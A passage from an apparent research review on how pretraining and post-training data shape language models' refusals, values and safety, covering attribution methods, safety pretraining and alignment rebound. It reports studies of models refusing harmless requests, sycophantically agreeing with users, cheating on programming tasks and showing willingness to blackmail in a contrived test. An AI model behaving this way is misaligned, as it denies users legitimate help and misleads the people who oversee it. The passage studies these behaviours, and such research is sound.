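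The researchers used factual questions to compare TrackStar with an ordinary search engine that ranks passages by shared words. The search engine put a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of questions, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and the search engine's by 0.83%.

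The passages that most influenced the model often didn't contain the fact. When the model correctly named the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was about someone else named Alemayehu, so the model may have been guessing from the first name. But TrackStar's results came closer to the search engine's as the model grew and trained for longer, so larger models may depend more on passages that state the fact.

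The extra training step is a fairly easy test for TrackStar, because its score is close to a prediction of what such a step will do. The test doesn't show how the model would have turned out if the passage had never been in its training data.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for training text that matches a model's answer but does not measure whether that text influenced the answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It finds the longest stretches of an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain unusual words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. The process takes about four and a half seconds. If an answer states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open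 a page containing the same words and check where it came from.

This is convenient for tracing provenance, because most of the pretraining documents come with a web address. But Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't read a match as a cause of the answer, or even as support for it. Exact matching is also easy to defeat. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a longer piece of code first after the variables were renamed. Opinions are even easier to reword than code, so exact matching will probably miss many of their sources too.

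### Why matching, influence and cause come apart

Suppose a model writes that "the death penalty has no place in a civilised country". Text matching might find a newspaper column that quotes this sentence to attack it. An influence method might give a high score to an essay about prison reform that never mentions execution but makes the word "civilised" more likely in this kind of argument. If a developer deleted both documents and retrained the model, the retrained model would probably give the same answer, because thousands of other documents express the same view.

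That last problem affects any method that scores documents one at a time. When many documents teach the same thing, removing one changes nothing, although removing all of them could change a great deal. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that the scores of individual documents don't add up to the effect of the group. Two training runs on the same text can also differ, by chance, by more than one document's effect. *f-INE* (2025) tries to account for this randomness when estimating influence. One of its test cases is a small set of training answers slanted against a named politician, such as Joe Biden. But the slanted examples come late in training and are all of one kind, which makes them much easier to trace than a view that a model picked up from the whole web.

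In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a check that earlier studies lacked. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical construction from samples of Common Corpus, trained small models with and without those sentences, and confirmed that the model trained without them hadn't learned the construction. They then tested whether three influence methods, including TrackStar, picked out the removed sentences as important. They did the same for facts. High-scoring passages were relevant on average, but many didn't contain the construction or the fact.

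A political view would be harder to isolate than a grammatical construction, because a model can learn it from tone, the choice of examples or what an author leaves out. To repeat the test for values, a team would have to find and remove every document expressing the view, then show that a model retrained without them no longer had it.

The closest anyone has come to tracing a model's views back to its training documents is research on toxic language. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the documents behind a small model's toxic output. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model considerably worse at predicting text. The scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text.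 When the team corrected for this and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to a billion parameters.

Coalson and colleagues' result suggests that a document is sometimes too large a unit for tracing a model's views. If a few words in an otherwise decent article cause the harm, labelling the whole article as good or bad will mislead, and labelling everything from its publisher will mislead further.

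### Influence by type of source

No study found so far adds up the influence of each type of source, such as newspapers, court opinions, library books and forums, on a model's values or safety. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) calculates influence by source, but it does so to price training data, and it measures how much a source reduces prediction error. It averages the scores of up to five documents from each source and uses the result only to supplement other measures.

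Anyone extending this to values would have to choose between average and total influence. Suppose a library's million documents have an average influence of 3 on some answer, and 100 million web pages have an average of 1. The library's text is three times as influential per document, but the web pages have about 33 times as much influence in total. A library promoting its collection would quote the average, while a developer would need the total to explain the model's present behaviour. Neither figure would predict the effect of increasing the library's share.

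The study of Chinese state media found that other sites copy official wording, so labeling sources by web address would also credit much of the influence of a government's text to ordinary websites.

Removing whole sources and retraining avoids most of these difficulties, because it measures each source's effect directly. Longpre and colleagues did this with the Pile, but they measured toxic output and skill rather than the models' views. Repeating the experiment with several runs for each source, and asking the models about the 32 Supreme Court cases, would give better evidence of where a model's views come from than any attribution score now available.

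## Where refusals come from

Refusals are easier to recognise than political views because most of them begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A base model will produce one only if its training text makes refusal a likely reply to a request. Older text has some examples, such as servants in novels who won't carry out a wicked order and model letters in etiquette manuals for declining an invitation. But it contains very few exchanges in which an assistant politely explains why it won't help with something harmful, such as building a bomb. Those exchanges became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and people began posting its answers online. A library corpus that stops in 1930 and a recent web crawl could therefore produce very different refusal rates because of their dates alone.

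### Chatbot text in web crawls

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024) measures how often successive Common Crawl snapshots contain seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. People use most of these expressions too, so the count is only a rough proxy for machine-written text. Only "as a large language model" is typical of refusals.

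Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured machine-written text more directly by running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from snapshots between 2019 and 2026 and correcting for the detectors' errors. By August 2026, language models had written or edited text on about 24% of pages, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 29.5% on .com sites, 6.1% on .edu sites and 5.8% on .gov sites. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) reports a similar rise among new sites, with machine-written text dominating 2.0% of those from late 2022 and 25.0% of those from early 2025.

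Recent text from universities and governments should therefore contain less chatbot writing than commercial pages do, but it will still contain some, as newspapers do. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025 that found signs of AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers.

These figures cover all machine-written text, most of which probably contains no refusals. A shop that asks ChatGPT for a product description, for example, will publish the description and delete any refusal. Refusals are more likely to reach a crawl through posted conversations and articles about chatbots. Quality filters may then increase the share of refusals in the data. The classifier that ranked Olmo 3's web pages was trained partly on ChatGPT conversations, so it may give higher scores to pages that resemble them.

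### Base models that refuse

Researchers used to assume that models learned to refuse only in post-training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests. A few months later, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested this on three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests, formatted as a conversation with the assistant's reply next, and counted replies that opened with a common refusal phrase.

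The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

ChatGPT refusals that leaked into the training text may explain some of the models' refusals, but probably not all of them. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. The first LLaMA also refused about half of the harmful requests, though its web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kissane and colleagues add that another team had found refusals in the base version of Llama 2, whose text ends in September 2022. In a follow-up test reported in the discussion below their post, Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, refused 13% of the time.

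The older models refused in a different style. Base LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. When the researchers strengthened the base model's tendency to refuse, it often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which they call "incompetent refusal". Pythia refused every harmful request once the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant, but many of those refusals were also incompetent in this sense.

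One commenter suggested that models refuse because assistants in ordinary text often turn down harmful instructions. A base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples. If this is right, a model could learn some refusals from characters in old books, such as clerks, doctors and servants, and a chatbot's influence would show mainly in how refusals are worded and how often they occur.

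Filtering and synthetic data may also cause refusals. Google filtered "unwanted or unsafe utterances" out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, which may have left the model with fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests. Qwen 2's developers used its predecessor to generate training text and included instructions with answers, and commenters suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. One of the commenters who proposed these explanations conceded that neither fits the first LLaMA well.

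Kissane and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost stopped refusals in Qwen and Gemma but didn't work in LLaMA. The researchers conclude that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism in the two newer models and may have changed LLaMA more. The difference could be due to the lack of chatbot text in LLaMA's training data, but LLaMA was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, which could explain it too.

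But a model can have this internal direction without refusing. Arditi and colleagues found that it separated harmful from harmless requests in four base models about as well as in their chat versions. The direction may partly reflect recognition that a request is harmful, which a model could learn from crime reports or novels. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training changes the direction, and that the base model's direction has only a limited effect in the post-trained model. Pretraining may therefore teach a model distinctions that refusals rely on without determining how the assistant will use them.

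### Testing the date of the text

LLaMA and Gemma differ in many ways, so comparing them is a poor test of whether chatbot text in training data causes refusals. A better test would use models that differ only in the year of their web text. Hugging Face has already trained a set like this and compared the models' benchmark scores. For each Common Crawl snapshot, it trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens, making 192 models in all. Giving these models harmful requests would show whether refusals increase with snapshots from after early 2023, although models trained on so little text might produce mostly nonsense.

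Models trained on historical text would extend the comparison to text that predates chatbots. The offensive answers from Kocur's Polish model and Talkie's chat version are only examples, so they don't establish a refusal rate. A model that gives an offensive opinion might still refuse to help with a murder. A test of Talkie would have to use the base model, because Claude helped train the chat version.

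Standard lists of harmful requests would not suit these models, because they include requests for things like malware, which did not exist in 1930. Researchers would need to ask about crimes of the period, such as poisoning a relative with arsenic or forging a banknote. They would also have to read the replies, because a count of phrases like "As an AI" would miss refusals like "I must decline to assist in so wicked a purpose". Talkie's web-trained twin is the natural comparison, but it was trained on FineWeb, which includes crawls from after ChatGPT's release. If the twin refused more often, exposure to chatbot text would be a likelier cause than any general difference between web pages and library books.

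### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) deliberately put refusals into the pretraining text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mix of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and changed how they treated harmful passages.

The team began by scoring web text for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5. A language model and a smaller classifier each scored the text, and the team kept the higher score to miss as little harmful material as possible. This strict filter also flagged some harmless text. One model that the team tried and rejected gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

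Llama 3.1 then rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain what was harmful about them. It used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a mother explains the picture and the racism behind it to her child. The rewritten collection contains about 100 billion tokens.

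The team turned the worst passages, those with scores of 4 or 5, into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. It often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or roles such as student and teacher. It also had Llama turn these dialogues into moral-education articles in the style of an educational website.

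The last step inserted a special tag into harmful text at random points, equal in number to 5% of the passage's length. Once a model has learned to predict the tag, its predictions can also serve as a warning. A method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models then had post-training that included examples of refusals, after which they complied with hardly any harmful requests, whatever their pretraining text. Differences appeared when the team trained the finished models further on harmless school mathematics, which can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows the attack success rate after the mathematics training, which is the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

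| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original mix, with no safety filter | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten passages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral-education text added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tags added | About 8% |

Training only on safe text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this was because it had never learned to recognise harmful requests and so had no basis for handling them. Rewriting the harmful passages lowered the rate of harmful responses by about ten points from that level, and adding refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5. The team's own figures show that moral education then lowered it by about five points, the least of any addition, although the team describes it as the largest gain. Moral education might have achieved more if it had come before the refusal dialogues.

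The tagged model also had some tagged examples in post-training, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But when the team used tags only in post-training, the rate was about 30%, which suggests that the tags in pretraining made a difference.

Even before post-training, when given the beginning of a harmful text, the ordinary model completed it 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

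*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, again found that training on safe text alone gave the least safe base model. The researchers also varied when the rewritten passages and refusals first appeared. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when these additions began after 20% or 60% of training, but with SafeBeam they were safest when the additions began at the start. Models that began later saw fewer of the additions, but safety didn't simply rise with the amount, so timing itself probably matters.

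The safe-only model is a poor proxy for one trained on a library corpus, because old books contain poisonings, massacres and racial abuse, and the safety score would have removed many of those passages. The result is still evidence that clean, respectable text isn't enough to make a model refuse. The additions that worked were nearly all machine-written, based on the most harmful part of the web. A developer could make the same additions to a library corpus but, as with Llama's content warnings in Common Corpus, the library's own text wouldn't explain any improvement.

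In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain why removing harmful text may not be enough. They built a small artificial world of drugs and their effects, and counted text as harmful only if it started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it. After they removed all such text, an attacker who supplied the first word of the answer could still get the model to name a drug with that effect 30.6% of the time. The model had learned the links between drugs and effects from ordinary side-effect warnings and reversed them. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. Medical libraries contain many such warnings and need to keep them.

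### Refusing too much

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested Maini and colleagues' finished, released model and found that it refused many harmless requests. Asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, it declined on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. It also refused to help with an advertisement for nappies. Despite being trained on six times as much text as an ordinary model of the same size, it scored 13% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with the ordinary model's 27%.

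Maini and colleagues had reported the opposite on their own test of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where safety pretraining made the model somewhat more helpful. Both results could be right, because Maini and colleagues compared models with nearly identical post-training, while the ordinary model in the retest differed in both pretraining and post-training. The retest shows that the released model refuses too much, but the cause could be the conversations it was trained on after pretraining.

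The two studies also report different attack rates on the same test of base models. Li, Tang and colleagues' ordinary model completed 9.89% of the harmful texts, while Maini and colleagues reported 44% for theirs. Comparisons between models within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons across the two. A model can also have a low attack rate because it is incompetent, the same problem that makes KL3M's low toxicity hard to interpret.

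### Refusals and values

Refusing requests is different from having good values. Pythia's incompetent refusals aren't evidence of concern for anyone. A model could decline every question about explosives and still write that married women shouldn't work. Another might rarely refuse, but answer a question about revenge by talking the person out of it.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, shows that many tests of values partly measure refusals. It uses an existing test with 43,960 requests, each of which makes a model favour one of two values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. A language model judges the answers, and the results produce a ranking of 265 values. For some values, a refusal usually counts as the strongest support. For instance, a model can show great respect for intellectual property by declining to help.

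The researchers calculated how often each value was associated with refusals and compared the results with how 12 leading models ranked the values. Claude models tended to give high ranks to the values most often associated with refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them low. Much of the apparent difference in values between these models could therefore come from how readily they refuse.

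The team then built a second version of the test from requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, and removed refusals from the example answers used for scoring. On this version, the changes in a model's values after further training still followed the old refusal scores to some extent, but less closely. Refusing and caring about safety therefore overlap, but neither fully explains the rankings. The researchers also found a separate contrast inside the models between emotional and logical values, which has no obvious connection with refusing.

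*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also includes an attempt to trace a missing refusal to its source. After preference training, Olmo 3 began validating the beliefs of a user with psychosis. The training pair with the highest influence score favoured complying over refusing, as expected. But the pair with the lowest score favoured refusing, and the scores couldn't explain why the first kind of pair had outweighed the second. The search also covered only post-training data, so it can't show which web pages or books influenced the base model.

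Maini and colleagues' tests measured compliance with harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones and general ability. The moral-education articles and the rewritten page about lynching might also have changed the model's views on race or violence, but those tests would not have detected this. To check, someone could run the refusal-free values test on the models from each row of their table. If the rankings barely moved while the attack rate fell from 43.8% to 20%, the added text would have taught the models to refuse without changing much else.

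## How much of the effect remains after post-training

A difference between base models matters to most users only if it survives post-training. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the differences in compliance with harmful requests nearly disappeared after post-training, then reappeared after further training on mathematics. Results like this could mean that post-training decides an assistant's values and pretraining only supplies the raw material. In that case, a developer who replaces web pages with library books should expect little change in the finished assistant. They could also mean that post-training only hides tendencies left by pretraining, in which case the change might not appear until a customer trains the model further.

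### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining leaves lasting tendencies because of a property they call elasticity. Suppose a developer aligns a model by training it on examples of good behaviour. The model is elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment did, can return it to within a small fixed distance of its original behaviour. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that behaviour faster when trained in the opposite direction.

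They explain this by treating a language model as a compression program. A program that predicts text well can store it in little space by giving short codes to likely tokens. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't capture every pattern in its training data, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset well.

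Now add a small third dataset to the pretraining text and the alignment text. Ji and colleagues derive that the model gets worse at compressing both of the older datasets, at rates related roughly by

rate for alignment text ≈ k × rate for pretraining text

where k is the size of the pretraining text divided by the size of the alignment text. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text, the model loses its fit to the alignment text about 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

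To test resistance, the team trained three Llama models on example answers and saved each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. To test rebound, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on up to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers started out safest, but their safety declined fastest and they ended up less safe than the others. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

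The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment. The bigger problem is that the theorem treats the datasets as if the model learned them together, when in practice the order matters a great deal. A few thousand Chinese state news articles changed a model's answers because they came late in training, even though the model had already learned from far more text.

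The resistance experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. All the saved versions had already had some alignment training, so returning to an earlier version only meant returning to less of it. The training errors also come from different sets of answers, and one set may be easier to predict. The rebound result is better evidence that alignment can be fragile. But Ji and colleagues did not compare models with different kinds of pretraining text, so it doesn't follow that a model trained on library collections would rebound to the values of librarians or of Victorian writers.

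### Which stage sets a model's stances

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training shapes a model's values. The team repeatedly tested four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with three to eight billion parameters, during post-training. The test has 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance, so a drift of 0.10 towards support means that the average probability of support rose by ten percentage points.

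Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, changed the stances quickly. Training the smallest Llama on WildChat's ChatGPT conversations raised neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach a view on immigration.

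Preference training on pairs of answers usually changed the stances less. On climate change, though, two of the three algorithms Bhatia and colleagues tried raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, so their description of the effect as minimal is too strong for some of their results. They attribute the mostly small changes to the standard pairs, in which the two answers tend to differ in style and length but take much the same stance. They tested this with 9,453 prompts for which another model had written one supportive and one opposing answer. When the supportive answers were marked as better, the DPO algorithm produced a drift of 0.53 towards support for immigration. When the opposing answers were marked as better, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Another algorithm, PPO, barely moved the model in either direction, because it penalises the model for moving away from its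 starting point.

Preference training can change a model's values, as it did in Olmo 3. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, the MATS researchers ranked 265 values in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning, which included explicit safety examples, then fell during preference training. Reinforcement learning then changed little, probably because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports that the same model's rate of agreeing with users to please them more than doubled after preference training.

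The MATS team also tried to predict such changes from the data without training a model. For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the rejected answer from its activity on the preferred one. They then averaged the differences and measured how far the result pointed in the direction of each value. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes for Olmo 3's preference training, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, most of the change was a drop in the model's tendency to refuse, and they think the method is probably just detecting that.

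Contrary to one of the predictions, a dataset meant to teach harmlessness made Olmo less safe. The dataset's preferred answers were safer than its rejected ones, but much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. The effect of post-training data therefore depends on the model being trained, and the same data could push a library-trained model and a web-trained model in different directions.

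In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training can remove an existing preference. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' majority answers to survey questions, after which the copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to equal agreement with both parties. Preference training on a balanced mixture changed the copies' agreement little, and in some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored the balance. These preferences came from earlier post-training, so the experiment is only an analogy for preferences learned from a pretraining corpus.

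Liu and colleagues' models also tended to exaggerate the majority opinion in their post-training data, at least on questions the data covered. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about six to one in Olmo 3's example conversations, so the same post-training could give two quite different base models similar politics.

### What the base model contributes

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data used to post-train two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base had more similar bias patterns than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining. They trained each combination three times and found that chance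 also affected the patterns, but less than the base model did.

This is good evidence that some differences from before post-training survive it, but the text may not have caused them, since OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as corpus. The biases are also errors of reasoning, and a model could keep them even if post-training changed the views it expresses on immigration.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to values. A reward model scores an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, and developers usually make one by further training an existing language model on human preferences. The study put questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten leading reward models and recorded the score for every word in each model's vocabulary. Models built on Meta's Llama gave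 relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten top words for the Gemma group included five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement for the Llama group.

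The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way before post-training. The team then trained its own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 pairs of answers to make the difference small. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team deliberately used a method that preserved more of the original model.

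There is a mathematical reason to expect some of the starting point to survive. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying aims at

final probability ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose one model starts with odds of 2 to 1 for "freedom" over "love", and another with odds of 1 to 2. If the reward favours "love" by a factor of ten, the odds become 1 to 5 and 1 to 20. Both assistants will now usually answer "love", but the fourfold difference between them is still there. A reward model built on the same base could widen it, because the base model's leaning would then affect the reward too.

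The result suggests that a difference between base models can survive a fairly large amount of preference training. But one-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for the word "freedom" may not affect the advice a model gives. No one outside Meta and Google can say which part of the training text caused the difference. Llama and Gemma were also both trained largely on web text, so the result doesn't show what a library corpus would do.

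The two positions are easier to reconcile if a general tendency and its particular expressions come from different stages of training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. They presented each model with a moral verdict as its own, then measured how much more often it changed that verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Most models already yielded to disagreement before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the difference between the two rates rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after midtraining introduced text with instructions. Post-training typically changed the difference by about 0.11, up or down.

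But the base model's behaviour poorly predicted which questions the finished model would give way on under pressure. After Huang and Cai controlled for how Tülu 3 8B behaved without pressure, using the version saved after preference training as the predictor removed 85% of the prediction error. Using a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%. If values work like this, a corpus might affect how deferential a model is in general, while post-training determines whether it defers about, say, a medical diagnosis or a broken promise.

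### Talkie and its modern judge

Talkie's pretraining text contains almost nothing written after 1930, so any modern attitudes in its chat version would most likely have come from post-training. The first stage of post-training was supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers from etiquette manuals and reference books of the same period.

Claude was first used in the next stage, preference training. Levine and colleagues generated requests to summarise a document, supply information or continue a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers, and training made the higher-rated ones more likely. The last stage used a filtered set of conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

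A judge can change a model's values just by rating its answers. A base model trained on a century of books can produce many different opinions, and the judge's ratings determine which become common. For example, if Talkie is asked whether a married woman should keep her job, one answer in ten might say yes, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the judge's ratings multiply those odds by nine, half of the answers will say yes. Every sentence could still have come from a writer of the 1920s, but the new proportion would reflect the preferences of the judge, a 2026 chatbot.

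Claude rated how well Talkie followed instructions, not whether it agreed with Talkie's morals, but the two are hard to separate. A judge might consider a courteous, balanced reply more helpful than a blunt one, and so reward more tolerant opinions along with courtesy. The smaller Talkie's habit of answering in listicles is evidence that the judge's tastes influenced the model's style.

A model can pick up traits from another model's ordinary answers. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with answers from different models. Two odd traits, refusing to believe that the year was 2026 and being willing to commit blackmail in a contrived test, largely depended on which model had written the answers. Replacing Gemini's answers on 5–10% of the prompts removed a trait, but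 deleting those prompts did almost nothing, because the model still learned the trait from the remaining answers. A third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, depended less on which model had written the answers and seemed to differ between base models. The experiment concerns imitation, so it applies more directly to Talkie's last step than to its judge.

Modern influence evidently didn't replace all of Talkie's older views. Even after all of this training, the chat version still told Polay, Farr and Jack that black and white people should be kept separate. Comparing how Talkie completes Yakura and colleagues' 12 unfinished sentences before and after post-training would give a rough measure of how much had changed. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their historical base models as judges. If these judges behave as reward models do, they would inherit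 the outlook of their own training text, which is what the team wants here.

### What this predicts for a commercial assistant

Suppose a company replaces a tenth of its web text with library and licensed books and leaves its post-training unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues' results predict that users would notice little difference on topics the example conversations cover well, such as immigration or abortion. Christian and colleagues' results predict that some leanings would survive in what the assistant emphasises, particularly where its post-training data gives no clear direction. Ji and colleagues' work suggests that larger differences could reappear if a customer trained the assistant further, especially on examples that contradict its earlier alignment.

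Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than about 15 billion parameters and fairly light post-training. The Norwegian Mímir project gave the same post-training to models trained with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, but it used only about 5,000 instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* used over two million conversations and preference pairs, but no reinforcement learning. Commercial developers use all these methods, often repeatedly and with data aimed at specific faults, so a difference that remains after a few thousand examples might disappear in a commercial model.

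The best evidence at commercial scale is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished models. Both versions cheated on programming tasks, refused harmless requests and made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas at very similar rates. Heavy reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned earlier. But the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of supervised fine-tuning, and Google DeepMind cautions against applying the result to other model families.

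Larger models might also retain more of their pretraining. Ji and colleagues found stronger rebound in larger models, and the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally widened with size in both Llama and Gemma. But after reinforcement learning, OpenAI's documents about aligned and misaligned AIs made little difference to the ordinary chat behaviour of a model about the size of o4-mini. Small models are therefore an unreliable guide to larger ones, since they could exaggerate the effect of a corpus because their post-training is light, or understate it because they are small.
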